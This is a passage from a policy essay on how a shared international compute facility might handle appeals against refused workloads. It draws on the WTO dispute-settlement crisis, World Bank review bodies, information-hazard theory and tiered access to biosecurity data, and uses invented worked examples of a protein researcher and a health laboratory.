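*The role of the WTO in EU trade* (Stoll, Hagemejer and colleagues, 2026) lists the American complaints about the Appellate Body. Appeals took longer than the 90 days allowed, Appellate Body members stayed on after their terms to finish cases, and the Body reviewed facts, gave unnecessary opinions and expected panels to follow its earlier rulings. Some of this is fair, since the 90-day limit is in the treaty. At a meeting in November 2026, the United States said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, and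 that it could not accept a working Appellate Body while WTO members were still discussing reform. At the same meeting, 132 WTO members, about 80% of the total, asked for the 102nd time to start filling the Body's vacancies.

Besides removing the appeal, the vacancies let a losing government block a panel's report. The DSB cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so the government can file an appeal that nobody will hear and prevent adoption indefinitely. Reverse consensus does not solve this, because the report never reaches the vote.

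For example, China complained in March 2024 about the US Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that gave clean-energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used American steel and a minimum share of American components. A panel ruled in China's favour 22 months later, on 30 January 2026. As Naidu explains, the United States did not dispute that the bonuses broke WTO rules. It argued only that they protected public morals by keeping American money away from unfair trading practices.

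The panel looked at what ministers and senators had said when Congress passed the law. They had talked about energy security, supply chains and jobs, and none had framed the law in moral terms. The bonus also excluded steel from allies such as Japan and Canada, which nobody had accused of wrongdoing. The panel concluded that the moral purpose was not the real one. The United States appealed on 23 February and blocked the appointments again the next day.

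The panel never considered security, because the United States had invoked Article XXI only for a separate credit for electric cars, and China dropped that claim after Congress abolished the credit. But the panel's method would be useful to a facility's reviewer. If staff refused the protein researcher because of doubts about a collaborator and discovered the biological hazard only after the appeal arrived, the reviewer could compare the new reason with the notes staff made when they refused the application.

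Stoll and colleagues count 34 such appeals between 2018 and 2025, including nine by the United States, six by India and five by the EU. A WTO official put the number at 25 in September, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The two counts may start from different dates, as some of the 34 appeals were already waiting when the Appellate Body stopped work. Naidu notes that more than half came from developing countries, so the tactic has spread well beyond the United States, which made it possible.

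Even so, governments still use panels. They brought 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). In the two years to March 2026, the DSB adopted five panel reports that nobody appealed, and the parties settled eight other disputes. Howse found that panels also continued to follow the Appellate Body's old rulings, which gave governments some idea of what to expect. The system still works fairly well when both sides want a decision, but a state that the facility had refused could not assume that the other side wanted one.

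### The substitute appeal

In 2020 a group of WTO members agreed on a substitute for the missing appeal process in disputes among themselves, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses an existing provision that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration. Each participant promises in advance to take any appeal against another participant to three arbitrators from a standing pool and to accept the result.

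Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, including China, Japan, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the EU. Counting the EU's 27 countries separately brings the total to 61 WTO members, the figure given in the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined shortly before the March 2026 ministerial conference. The United States, India, South Korea and Indonesia had not joined. This autumn, the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, was still urging Indonesia to join, according to an interview reported in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

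By March 2026 the arbitrators had worked on only two disputes, one about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe and one about Chinese court orders in patent cases. In three others, the parties settled after the panel ruled. Okonjo-Iweala argued that the number of appeals is the wrong measure, because the main achievement is that participants no longer appeal into the void against each other. That is reasonable, but the arrangement binds only governments that chose to join, and the United States, whose veto created the problem, has not joined.

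The EU has also tried pressure. Since 2021, its law has allowed it to retaliate against a government that loses a dispute to the EU and then blocks the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. The EU considered using this power against Indonesia in a dispute over raw materials, but has never used it. Stoll and colleagues worry that it is becoming an empty threat. They also discuss a proposal to let the WTO's General Council appoint Appellate Body members by majority vote, which they think would be difficult because the rules give that job to the Dispute Settlement Body.

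WTO members are not close to agreeing on how to repair dispute settlement. Ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 failed to adopt a workplan for reforming the WTO, and dispute settlement is now being discussed separately from other reforms. In May the DSB's new chair proposed restarting the discussions from draft texts of 2024 (Kanth, 2026, *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks*). One proposal in those drafts would allow an appeal only if correcting the alleged mistake would materially change what the losing government had to do. The United States replied that members should first consider whether a reformed system was viable.

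*Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (Trade β Blog, 2026) reports that by September the members had agreed to begin by relearning how the system worked. They have since held information sessions on alternatives to litigation, on making panel reports final and on access for poorer countries. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expected the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and thought many reform proposals would weaken appeals rather than restore them.

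### The facility as defendant

The WTO's founders stopped a losing government from blocking a decision, but left it able to block the appointment of the people who decide appeals. They protected the panels by letting the Director-General choose panelists when the parties disagree, and panels have kept working. A facility's charter could give an outside official the same power to choose its reviewers. It could also state that reviewers stay in office until they are replaced, which would avoid the American complaint about Appellate Body members who served past the end of their terms.

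Vacancies on an appeal body would be even more damaging at a compute facility than at the WTO, because the refusal would presumably stay in force while the appeal waited. To keep a rival's laboratories away from the chips, a state would only need to veto appointments. The charter could discourage this by making the first reviewer's ruling final whenever no appeal body was sitting. Admitting applicants automatically would be riskier, because a government could then use the same veto to get a dangerous job approved.

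A self-judging security clause would leave even a fully staffed review body with nothing to decide. Nearly every contested refusal at a compute facility would involve security in some way, so staff could invoke the clause each time and the reviewer could only record that they had. Most WTO disputes, by contrast, are about ordinary trade, and the security exception does not affect them.

The American argument for self-judging clauses also depends on the defendant being a state. A WTO panel that rules against a security measure is telling a government how to protect its own people. The facility would have no population or territory to defend, and would be applying criteria its members had agreed on. Its members do have security interests, and the charter could respect them by letting each government decide what intelligence to share, without letting it decide someone else's application on unexplained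 suspicion.

The facility could also comply with a ruling more easily than a government can. It could run the protein job as soon as chips were free, whereas a government may need its parliament to repeal a tariff. Compliance might be harder if the machines stood in a member's territory and that government refused to switch them on. The dispute would then be between two states, and the WTO's procedure would fit it better than it fits an ordinary refusal of compute.

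## How much a refusal should explain about a dangerous workload

Courts often require decision-makers to give the gist of their reasons. That would suit the health laboratory better than the protein researcher, because detailed reasons for a hazard refusal can help a malicious applicant reapply. But if the facility withholds those reasons, the people it refuses by mistake (49 of the 67 in the invented example) cannot correct the misunderstanding.

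### Four kinds of secret

A refusal file could contain four kinds of secret.

| Secret | Example | Who could probably read it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard knowledge | What the finished protein model could help somebody make | Biologists with security clearance |
| Screening thresholds | The number of toxin sequences at which staff refuse a job | The reviewer, or anyone after staff change the number |
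| Intelligence about the applicant | A government's report that the health laboratory works for an army | A special advocate |
| Other applicants' data | A company's unpublished model that staff used for comparison | People who have signed a confidentiality agreement |

Of the kinds of information a refusal might withhold, only hazard knowledge and screening thresholds concern what makes a workload dangerous. Courts developed gists (summaries of secret evidence) and special advocates (security-cleared lawyers who represent the excluded party) to handle intelligence about people. The secure reading rooms that WTO panels use for business secrets would protect other applicants' data reasonably well.

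Hazard knowledge is harder to protect than a threshold because staff can change a leaked threshold next month, but a biologist who has learned how a model could help make a toxin cannot unlearn it. The risk of a disclosure also depends on how much it adds to what the applicant already knows. The protein researcher put the toxin sequences in the training data, so mentioning them in the refusal letter reveals very little compared with explaining which of them would give the model a dangerous ability, and why.

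American agencies mark classified documents paragraph by paragraph so that they can release the unclassified parts. Facility staff could similarly record which secret, if any, each passage of a file contains, rather than withhold the whole file because it contains several. A reviewer could then see whether they had withheld a routine administrative note as hazard knowledge.

Screening software for DNA orders protects two of these secrets at once. Companies that make DNA compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences. The order may be commercially valuable, and the list would be a guide to the worst hazards. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a project that the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019. Its software compares orders with the list while both are encrypted, so customers keep their designs private and nobody can extract the dangerous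 sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that free and private screening might win over countries that have hesitated to regulate for fear of putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

A facility could use a similar comparison for training data that a company won't show to foreign staff. However, the applicant would learn from a match only that something in the data is on the list, so the technique is more useful for protecting secrets than for explaining refusals.

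### The price of each explanation

The facility could explain its refusal to the protein researcher at four levels of detail. The percentages below are invented, and the numbers in brackets show how many of the 49 mistaken or 18 correct refusals each percentage represents.

| Level | What the letter contains | Wrong refusals later reversed | Dangerous applicants later admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
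| Bare refusal | Only the decision | 30% (14.7) | 1% (0.18) |
| Ground named | "Biological hazard" | 60% (29.4) | 2% (0.36) |
| Gist | "Your data include toxin sequences, and you plan to take the model away" | 75% (36.75) | 5% (0.9) |
| Full assessment | The staff's whole analysis, with tests and thresholds | 80% (39.2) | 20% (3.6) |

Applicants can get some refusals reversed even without an explanation, because they can guess the problem or ask somebody to check the file. The figures are based on the assumption that each detail added to a refusal helps honest applicants less than the one before and helps dangerous applicants more.

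Naming the ground for a refusal reverses another 14.7 wrong refusals and admits another 0.18 dangerous workloads, so it is worthwhile only if admitting one dangerous workload does less harm than about 82 wrong refusals. Giving the gist reverses 7.35 more wrong refusals and admits another 0.54 dangerous workloads, which lowers that limit to about 14 wrong refusals. Giving the full assessment reverses only 2.45 more and admits another 2.7 dangerous workloads, which lowers the limit to about 0.9. The full assessment therefore fails on almost any view, because nobody would build a screen if they thought a dangerous workload did less harm than one lost research project.

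The choice between the other levels depends on the expected harm from admitting a dangerous workload. Suppose a wrong refusal wastes $100,000 of research, and a dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm from admitting the model is $1 million, as much as ten wrong refusals, so the facility should give a gist. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm equals 100 wrong refusals, and the facility should not even name the ground. Experts could easily disagree about the chance by a factor of ten, which is enough to change how much the facility should explain.

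The limits also depend on the other inputs. For *W* wrong refusals and *D* right ones, the limit is *Wr*/(*Da*), where *r* is how much an explanation raises the share of wrong refusals that are reversed, and *a* is how much it raises the share of dangerous applicants who are admitted.

| Assumption | Limit for naming the ground | Limit for a gist | Limit for the full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
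| Original figures | 82 | 14 | 0.9 |
| More accurate screen: about 10 wrong refusals, 18 right | 16 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| More dangerous applications: 45 wrong refusals, 90 right | 15 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Only 6 of the 18 would misuse an explanation | 245 | 41 | 2.7 |
| A gist lets in 10% of dangerous applicants | 82 | 5 | 1.4 |

A more accurate screen weakens the case for explaining refusals, because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct. The fourth row may be the most realistic. If the other 12 applicants are honest, an explanation may lead them to drop the dangerous part of their workloads, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

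It is also doubtful that naming the ground for a refusal does any harm. Somebody who plans to misuse a protein model already knows that it is a biological hazard, so they may learn nothing from the stated ground. If so, the facility should name it, however bad the possible disaster.

### Bostrom's case for caution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the dangers of true information into types in *Information Hazards* (2011). A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, because a skilled person can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a particularly potent possibility, even if the facts are already public.

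The attention hazard weakens an argument the protein researcher might well make, that everything in the staff's assessment is already in the journals. An adversary has many possible ways of doing harm and may not know which would work. An assessment in which experts have picked out the most serious ones saves the adversary a lot of searching. A gist about toxin sequences saves much less.

A refusal without explanation also carries some risk. Bostrom warns that clumsy concealment can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. An applicant might draw the same conclusion from an expert body's unexplained refusal.

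Bostrom does not try to establish how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, and that when partial information causes the danger, the remedy may be to provide more. He also notes that secrecy has often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders who owe their power to their access to secrets. The facility's staff would have a similar interest, because a full explanation would expose their mistakes. They should have to justify each omission to the reviewer, as an EU authority must justify to a judge its decision to withhold evidence.

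### When hiding a rule makes decisions worse

Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which people change their applications to satisfy a rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a Jury, which chooses a rule for sorting applicants, and a Contestant, who knows the rule and can alter the application with some effort or expense. The Jury wants to judge the original application correctly, so it chooses a rule that accounts for the alterations. For one class of assumptions about the effort or expense, Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy.

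Many real decision-makers hide the rule instead. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when applicants then try to learn the rule from other people's results. Their "price of opacity" is err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*), the error rate when applicants respond to their guess at the rule, *f̂*, minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule, *f*. If the difference is positive, secrecy makes the decisions less accurate.

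A hypothetical bank illustrates why this can happen. Its applicants are creditworthy if their score before any manipulation is at least 60, and all of them can easily add up to 10 points without becoming more creditworthy. The bank therefore sets the pass mark at 70. If it publishes the mark, everyone who starts between 60 and 70 raises their score to 70 and gets a loan, and nobody who starts below 60 can reach it, so every decision is correct.

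Now suppose the bank hides the mark and applicants believe it is 68. Those who start between 60 and 68 climb to 68 and stop, and those between 68 and 70 make no effort, so the bank refuses them all. The applicants' guess was only two points too low, but every creditworthy person between 60 and 70 missed out on a loan because of it. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose result changes, because they can greatly outnumber the people whom the real and guessed rules classify differently.

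Keeping a rule secret must increase errors if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many applicants as the public rule misjudges. Suppose the public rule misjudges 3% of applicants and hiding it changes the result for 10%. At most 3 percentage points of those changes can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 4 points. Below that threshold, secrecy can either increase or reduce errors. In experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could increase errors substantially and that it particularly harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. A university in a country that had never used the facility would be at the same disadvantage.

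The model only partly fits a pooled facility. It treats wrongly refusing an applicant and wrongly accepting one as equally bad, which a facility would not. The bank also knew how far applicants could raise their scores. If some of them could add 15 points, a public mark of 70 would let in people who started at 55. Hiding the mark might keep them out, but it would also mean refusing everyone between 60 and 70. A facility worried about a pandemic might accept that trade-off even if a bank might not.

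Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that hiding the current rule can also make the decision-maker's results worse when applicants, unable to see it, respond to a weighted average of past rules. At a facility, researchers might copy the precautions that won approval two years ago, and staff might reject their application for lacking newer ones that nobody had announced.

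Decision-makers can disclose part of a rule rather than publish all of it or keep it secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models applicants who share an initial belief about which rule is in use, and a decision-maker who chooses what further information to release. According to a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a careful release can help qualified applicants pass without telling unqualified ones enough to get through. This gives some support for telling refused applicants the gist of the reason, but the result is theoretical, and staff could misjudge what applicants already believe.

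### Tiered release through IBBIS

Biologists have already set up a graded system for one set of sensitive material. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues published a paper in *Science* about screening DNA orders, but some of their data and code were too hazardous to publish. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted restraint.

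The researchers settled on tiered access, which they run with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. The paper is public, and the withheld material ranges from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Scientists apply to IBBIS for access, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert biosecurity committee decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.

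Microsoft does not mention any way to contest the committee's refusal. A scientist who is refused can still read the paper, but may be unable to check the parts that depend on restricted data. Being refused data matters less than being refused compute under a strict cap, because the scientist can usually go on with other work. But a committee that controls the only lawful copies of the data has the same kind of monopoly as whoever allocates the compute, on a smaller scale.

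The tiers are useful for hazard refusals because they depend on the reader as well as the material. The facility may object to the protein researcher's workload without doubting the researcher. After an identity check and a signed agreement, it could let a trusted university biologist read more of the assessment than an unknown company could. The agreement would do little to stop someone dishonest from using what they had read, so the facility would still have to withhold the most dangerous passages. This approach would also favour well-known institutions unless the facility gave others a practical way to establish trust.

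The IBBIS system also provides for declassification when the risks subside, for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes, and for an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. A facility could similarly publish old thresholds once it has replaced them, as long as they reveal nothing about the new ones. Researchers could then at least check whether staff had applied the old rules consistently.

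*Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard, so little is known yet about how well such committees judge requests.

### Published rules with secret thresholds

A facility could publish what it examines and keep the exact limits secret. The protein researcher would know, for example, that staff consider toxin sequences, what the model can design and whether the finished model will leave the facility. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) similarly recommends "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied" criteria for deciding who may use such tools.

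This would probably prevent many bad applications, but secret limits could cause the same trouble as the bank's hidden pass mark. Researchers would aim for what they believed was enough and narrowly miss. The bank could avoid this by announcing that 70 is enough without saying whether 69 would be. A facility could likewise promise to approve anything up to a published safe level and review everything above it individually.

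If a facility promised to approve any job that met certain conditions, dangerous applicants would also learn what they need to satisfy, so the conditions should make the job itself safer. A protein model trained without toxin sequences and kept inside the facility is less dangerous whatever its owner intends. A facility should not promise approval in return for a reassuring description of the project, because that does not make the job safer.

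A facility could also use secret thresholds to choose which workloads to inspect more closely, but refuse them only under published criteria. The researcher could then contest a refusal without learning what triggered the inspection. The US Internal Revenue Service similarly keeps secret the formula it uses to select tax returns for audit, but published law determines what the taxpayer owes.

A closer look takes time. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* lets users of its online biology models ask to work with restricted keywords or sequences by filling in a short form, but notes that a review may take up to 30 days, slightly longer than the protein researcher's entire run.

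### Technical experts with clearance

If the researcher cannot read the hazard assessment, a biologist with clearance could read it for them, much as a special advocate would. The researcher would choose the biologist from a list and explain the project to them before they saw the assessment. The biologist would then look for scientific mistakes, such as a claim that the model could design working toxins when it can only sort known ones, and raise them with the reviewer.

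In the invented example, suppose the facility told applicants only the ground for refusal and gave the full assessment to these experts. If this raised the share of wrong refusals reversed from 60% to 70%, it would correct another 4.9 mistakes without telling applicants anything more. But experts can also win appeals that should fail. If they persuaded the reviewer to admit one of the 18 dangerous jobs, the arrangement would be worthwhile only if that job did less harm than about five wrong refusals. The reviewer would therefore need independent scientific advice too.

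The experts may not agree. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience told a National Academies workshop that the people who reviewed an earlier report on the DNA-screening project before publication had widely varying opinions, which were related to how each of them perceived the risk. If three experts each had an independent 75% chance of being right, a majority would be right about 84% of the time. But a majority vote helps much less when experts agree on the facts and differ over how much risk to accept, because the outcome then depends on who picks the panel.

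Recruiting experts would also be difficult. Only a few biologists may understand a particular kind of protein model, and they are likely to be the researcher's collaborators or competitors. Each additional expert would also leave knowing the hazardous details. The facility could limit this by using a small standing group, but the same people would then judge the whole field's work for years, and a researcher who had quarrelled with one of them might reasonably object.

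### A modified workload instead of an explanation

Staff could also skip the explanation and tell the applicant which version of the job they would approve. They might let the protein researcher train the same model without certain files, or run the original job if the finished model stays inside the facility. American export officials already describe changes that might lead them to reconsider a licence application, but they also have to give reasons.

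Carter and Butchello recommend something similar for biological AI tools. They sort tools into four risk levels and would fully release only the least risky ones to everyone. Developers of the other tools could check users less strictly if they kept the model on their own machines and let people send it requests. The developer can then monitor use and keep the built-in safeguards, which somebody with a complete copy could remove. Google DeepMind, for example, gives any user this kind of access to a version of its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, but lets only academic and other noncommercial users download the model itself.

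A hosted model might be nearly as good as a copy for the protein researcher. Colleagues could send it questions, and staff could stop the service if its answers proved dangerous. But every later use would still depend on the facility, which may be awkward for a hospital that needs the model at short notice or a company that wants to build a product on it. A journal might also ask for the model so that other scientists could check the results.

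An offer to approve a modified workload can disclose as much as a summary of the reasons for refusal. If staff propose removing 40 named files, the researcher can infer that the problem lies in those files. Staff could reveal less by proposing several changes together, but an honest applicant might then give up useful data unnecessarily. They could also offer standard packages, such as hosted access with a smaller model, to everyone refused because of biological risk. These would disclose little but would fit many projects badly.

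The benefit of offering a modified job depends on how much that job is worth to the applicant. Suppose 70% of the 49 wrongly refused applicants accept an offer, so that 34 can run something. If the modified job is worth half as much to them as the original, the offers do as much good as about 17 reversals, compared with 29 from simply naming the ground for refusal. An offer is therefore a poor substitute for an explanation when staff have misunderstood the project. Researchers should be able to accept the modified run while continuing their appeal, because otherwise staff could use a mediocre offer to end a dispute they would have lost.

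## Two refusals taken through a possible appeal procedure

A researcher who accepts a modified run but continues the appeal still needs someone to hear it, ideally before the grant ends. The bodies in this table already hear comparable complaints.

| | Ombudsperson | Inspection Panel | Sanctions Board | WTO panels | Courts with special advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | A listed person or organisation | Two or more people whom a project has harmed | An accused firm or person | A member government | A person the government has acted against |
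| What they review | Whether the listing has a credible basis now | Whether the Bank followed its own policies | Whether misconduct happened, and the penalty | Whether a measure breaks the treaty | Whether the decision was lawful or justified |
| Who sees the secrets | The Ombudsperson, if the state agrees | The Panel, in the Bank's files | The Sanctions Board | Panelists and approved readers, but states can withhold security evidence | The judge and the special advocate |
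| What the complainant learns | The allegations, as far as secrecy allows, and later a redacted report | The full report, in a reading room | The accusation and most of the evidence | The other side's arguments and most of its evidence | The open case, sometimes with a gist of the rest |
| Binding force | Removal stands unless the whole Committee objects or the Council intervenes | None | Final | Binding unless all members object or the loser appeals into the void | Binding |
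| Duration | 12½ to 16 months in recent cases | About a year on paper | About 10 months | Up to three years with an appeal | No common limit |

The Sanctions Board's figure of ten months adds two averages from the World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion*, which covers the decade to mid-2025. The parties took 5.9 months after the appeal to complete their submissions, and the Board took another 4.3 to decide. The World Bank Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) allow up to 97 working days to register a complaint, authorise an investigation and offer mediation. The Panel then has six weeks to publish a plan and aims to finish within six months, so a report could take about a year even if everyone kept to this schedule.

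All five put the case before someone who did not make the original decision, and none promises the complainant access to secret intelligence. The disputed measure also normally continues during the review. The Inspection Panel, for instance, cannot delay or stop a project it is investigating, although it can warn the Bank's directors about imminent harm. For a compute facility, leaving a refusal in force during an appeal is safe but gives staff little reason to hurry.

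The bodies differ most in who makes the final decision. The Sanctions Board and the courts can settle a case themselves, while the outcome depends on a voting rule for the Ombudsperson and WTO panels, and on the Bank's directors for the Inspection Panel. Only the Sanctions Board lets a private applicant get a fresh decision from outsiders without going to court, but its process is still too slow for a four-week run.

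### A procedure built from these parts

The following procedure is hypothetical. No treaty draft contains it, and the time limits are only suggestions.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Staff name the ground for the intended refusal, give a gist where that is safe, and suggest changes | 14 days to answer | American export licensing, and European courts for the gist |
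| Recheck | An officer who had no part in the decision confirms or drops the refusal | 7 days | The World Bank's first-tier review |
| Request | The applicant asks for an independent review | 7 days | The Sanctions Board |
| Independent review | A reviewer decides afresh, with help from cleared biologists or a special advocate | 28 days, or 60 if another state holds the evidence | The Sanctions Board and the British courts |
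| Governing board | The decision stands unless two thirds of the member states vote to reject it | 7 days | Reverse consensus at the UN and WTO, with a lower bar |
| Publication | The reviewer publishes a redacted summary | 30 days | The Sanctions Board and the Ombudsperson |

The recheck should take little time and money, but it may not change much. The World Bank's figures appear to show that 195 accused parties replied to its first-tier officer between mid-2006 and mid-2025. The officer withdrew four of the cases (2%), reduced the recommended penalty in 40 and left 151 unchanged. Most of the accusations may well have been sound, but the officer was reconsidering their own work, which is a good reason for the facility to give the file to somebody else.

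The two-thirds rule is a compromise between full reverse consensus and a simple majority. On a board of 15 states, ten votes could overturn the reviewer's decision, so any six governments could uphold it. Full reverse consensus would let a single government uphold it, which is risky when a mistake by the reviewer could release a dangerous model. A simple majority would make it easy for the board to overrule an unwelcome finding. The government whose tip led to the refusal should not vote, and neither should the applicant's.

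The board should also have to give safety reasons when it rejects a decision. ICIJ (2026) reported that, in the dispute over Cambodian microfinance, IFC management argued that the policies did not apply and that the investigation was therefore outside the watchdog's remit. A compute facility's board could use a similar argument to avoid discussing whether a protein model was dangerous.

The published summary could follow the Sanctions Board's decisions, which recount each case from the first allegations to the parties' arguments and explain the standard of proof (World Bank, 2025). The UN names only successful petitioners, while the Sanctions Board withholds the names of those it clears. The facility should probably not name any applicant, successful or not, without their consent, because even a successful appeal reveals that someone suspected the applicant.

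### The protein researcher

Suppose the facility sends the protein researcher a refusal on 1 March, citing a biological hazard because the training data include toxin sequences and the finished model would leave the facility. Staff would approve the run if the model stayed on their machines. The researcher answers on 15 March that other laboratories need their own copies to check the results. A second officer considers this and confirms the refusal on 22 March.

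The researcher asks for an independent review on 29 March, the deadline, and chooses a cleared biologist to read the hazard assessment. The biologist finds that staff based their estimate of the danger on a larger published model, which was also trained on laboratory measurements of toxicity. The researcher's data contain no such measurements. Staff reply that the sequences alone might be enough.

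The reviewer consults another cleared biologist, who works for neither side, and decides on 26 April that the run can go ahead. The model must stay inside the facility until staff have tested it. The governing board doesn't reject the decision, so the run starts on 3 May and finishes on 31 May.

The appeal works because the reviewer is willing to decide a scientific question. Another reviewer might defer to staff because they know more biology and their estimate was reasonable. If 40 of the 49 mistaken refusals in the invented example depended on such questions, a reviewer who always deferred could correct at most nine. The charter could require the reviewer to answer each disputed technical point in writing and to publish how often those answers differ from the staff's, since several years without a disagreement would mean either that the staff were remarkably good or that the reviewer was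 not checking their work.

The appeal takes nine weeks, which is still slow for a four-week run. If the researcher answered the notice in three days and requested the review a day after the recheck, the appeal would take 46 days. The reviewer's 28 days would be hard to shorten much further, because somebody has to read the code and data.

A 13-month review, typical of the Ombudsperson's recent cases, would be far worse, because by the end the researcher might well want to train a different model from the one under appeal. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks general AI models on a capabilities index. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which is about an eighth of the length of a 13-month review. Even GPT-4, which led for longer than any later model, did so for only about a year. The researcher's model isn't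 competing for that lead, though, and biology may move more slowly.

### The health laboratory

The health laboratory's notice also arrives on 1 March. It names a suspected military link and cites the tests for an army institute. By 15 March the laboratory has sent the contract for testing drinking water. The second officer cannot weigh the contract against a confidential report that only another government holds, and confirms the refusal on 22 March.

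The laboratory requests a review on 29 March, and the reviewer asks the other government for its evidence within 30 days. If the government cooperates, the laboratory's special advocate can read the report and might notice that it relies on the same contract and that the rest is guesswork. The reviewer decides by 28 May, and the governing board's week ends on 4 June, a little over three months after the notice.

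But the other government may refuse to show its evidence. Under the EU rule from *Kadi*, the reviewer would then disregard the tip. If staff had no other evidence, the refusal would lapse on 28 April, much as emergency changes lapse after 30 days in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. This protects the laboratory from an accusation that nobody will support with evidence. However, the reviewer could also disregard a true warning because the government that gave it was protecting an informant.

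The reviewer and advocate could reduce that risk by reading the file at the government's embassy, without copying it. The facility could also run the laboratory's job itself and return only the results, although this would not help much if a military sponsor wanted the results themselves. If the government still refused to show anybody the evidence, the charter would have to favour one side. Favouring the government would let any member keep a rival's laboratories out indefinitely, so the lapse seems the better rule, at least for jobs that carry little danger in themselves.

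Either applicant might also find on 29 March that there is no reviewer, because a member state has blocked the appointment. The charter could name a deputy in advance. The World Bank Group recently avoided a gap at the CAO in a similar way. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*, Ferretti (2026) gave about five weeks' notice, and the Boards named a temporary replacement within two weeks (CAO, 2026). But the Boards that chose the temporary head had just overruled the office. An outside official should therefore choose a facility's deputy before anybody knows which cases are coming.

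### Reserved chips and the cost of appeals

If all 67 refused applicants appealed and every run needed the same amount of computing, reserving a place for each would take about 7% as much capacity as the 933 admitted runs (67/933). The facility can avoid leaving chips idle for nine weeks by reserving a later slot and giving it to the next applicant if the appeal fails. The reviewer decides a week before the slot begins, which should be enough notice for someone with an approved job waiting.

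If the procedure reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones, it lets in about 39 sound projects and an average of 0.9 dangerous ones. The original screen had already missed two dangerous projects, so appeals raise the number that get through from 2 to 2.9, an increase of 45%.

The invented harms used earlier give a rough idea of whether this is worthwhile. They were $100,000 of research lost to each wrong refusal and a possible $10 billion disaster from a dangerous model. Suppose also that a recheck costs $3,000, that a full review costs $40,000 including the experts, and that 20 cases end at the recheck.

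| | 1 in 10,000 chance that a dangerous model causes the disaster | 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Research recovered | $3.9 million | $3.9 million |
| Expected harm from dangerous jobs admitted on appeal | $0.9 million | $9 million |
| Cost of rechecks and reviews | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
| Net result | Gain of $0.9 million | Loss of $7.2 million |

In the first case, the appeals are worth slightly more than they cost. If the recheck settled only one case, roughly the rate at which the World Bank's officer withdraws accusations, 66 would go to full review. The cost would rise to $2.8 million, leaving a gain of about $0.2 million.

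In the second case, the facility would need to make the jobs it admits on appeal much safer. Keeping the models inside would justify the procedure only if it cut the expected harm by about 80%. The table leaves out the value of treating people fairly and of learning where the screen goes wrong, and some states would support appeals for those reasons alone. The table suggests that identity and hazard appeals need different safeguards, because the harm from a mistaken admission depends heavily on the job.

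### What a successful applicant gets

Sending a case back to staff for reconsideration is the most cautious remedy, because the people who know the screen make the final decision. But it is slow, and staff could refuse again with better reasons. The reviewer should therefore decide the case if the file is complete, and send it back only if important information is missing. Different staff should then reconsider it within one week.

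A modified run may suit an applicant who mainly needs results, but negotiating one could be risky, because a researcher who offers to remove the toxin sequences may seem to admit that they were dangerous. Under the World Bank Inspection Panel's rules, investigators do not use information that the parties disclosed in mediation. The facility could similarly keep failed offers out of the file that the reviewer reads.

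For most applicants who win outright, the best remedy is probably the slot the facility has reserved. If that slot has passed, they should go to the front of the queue. The 40 or so successful appeals would add about 4% to the facility's workload, so other applicants would wait slightly longer.

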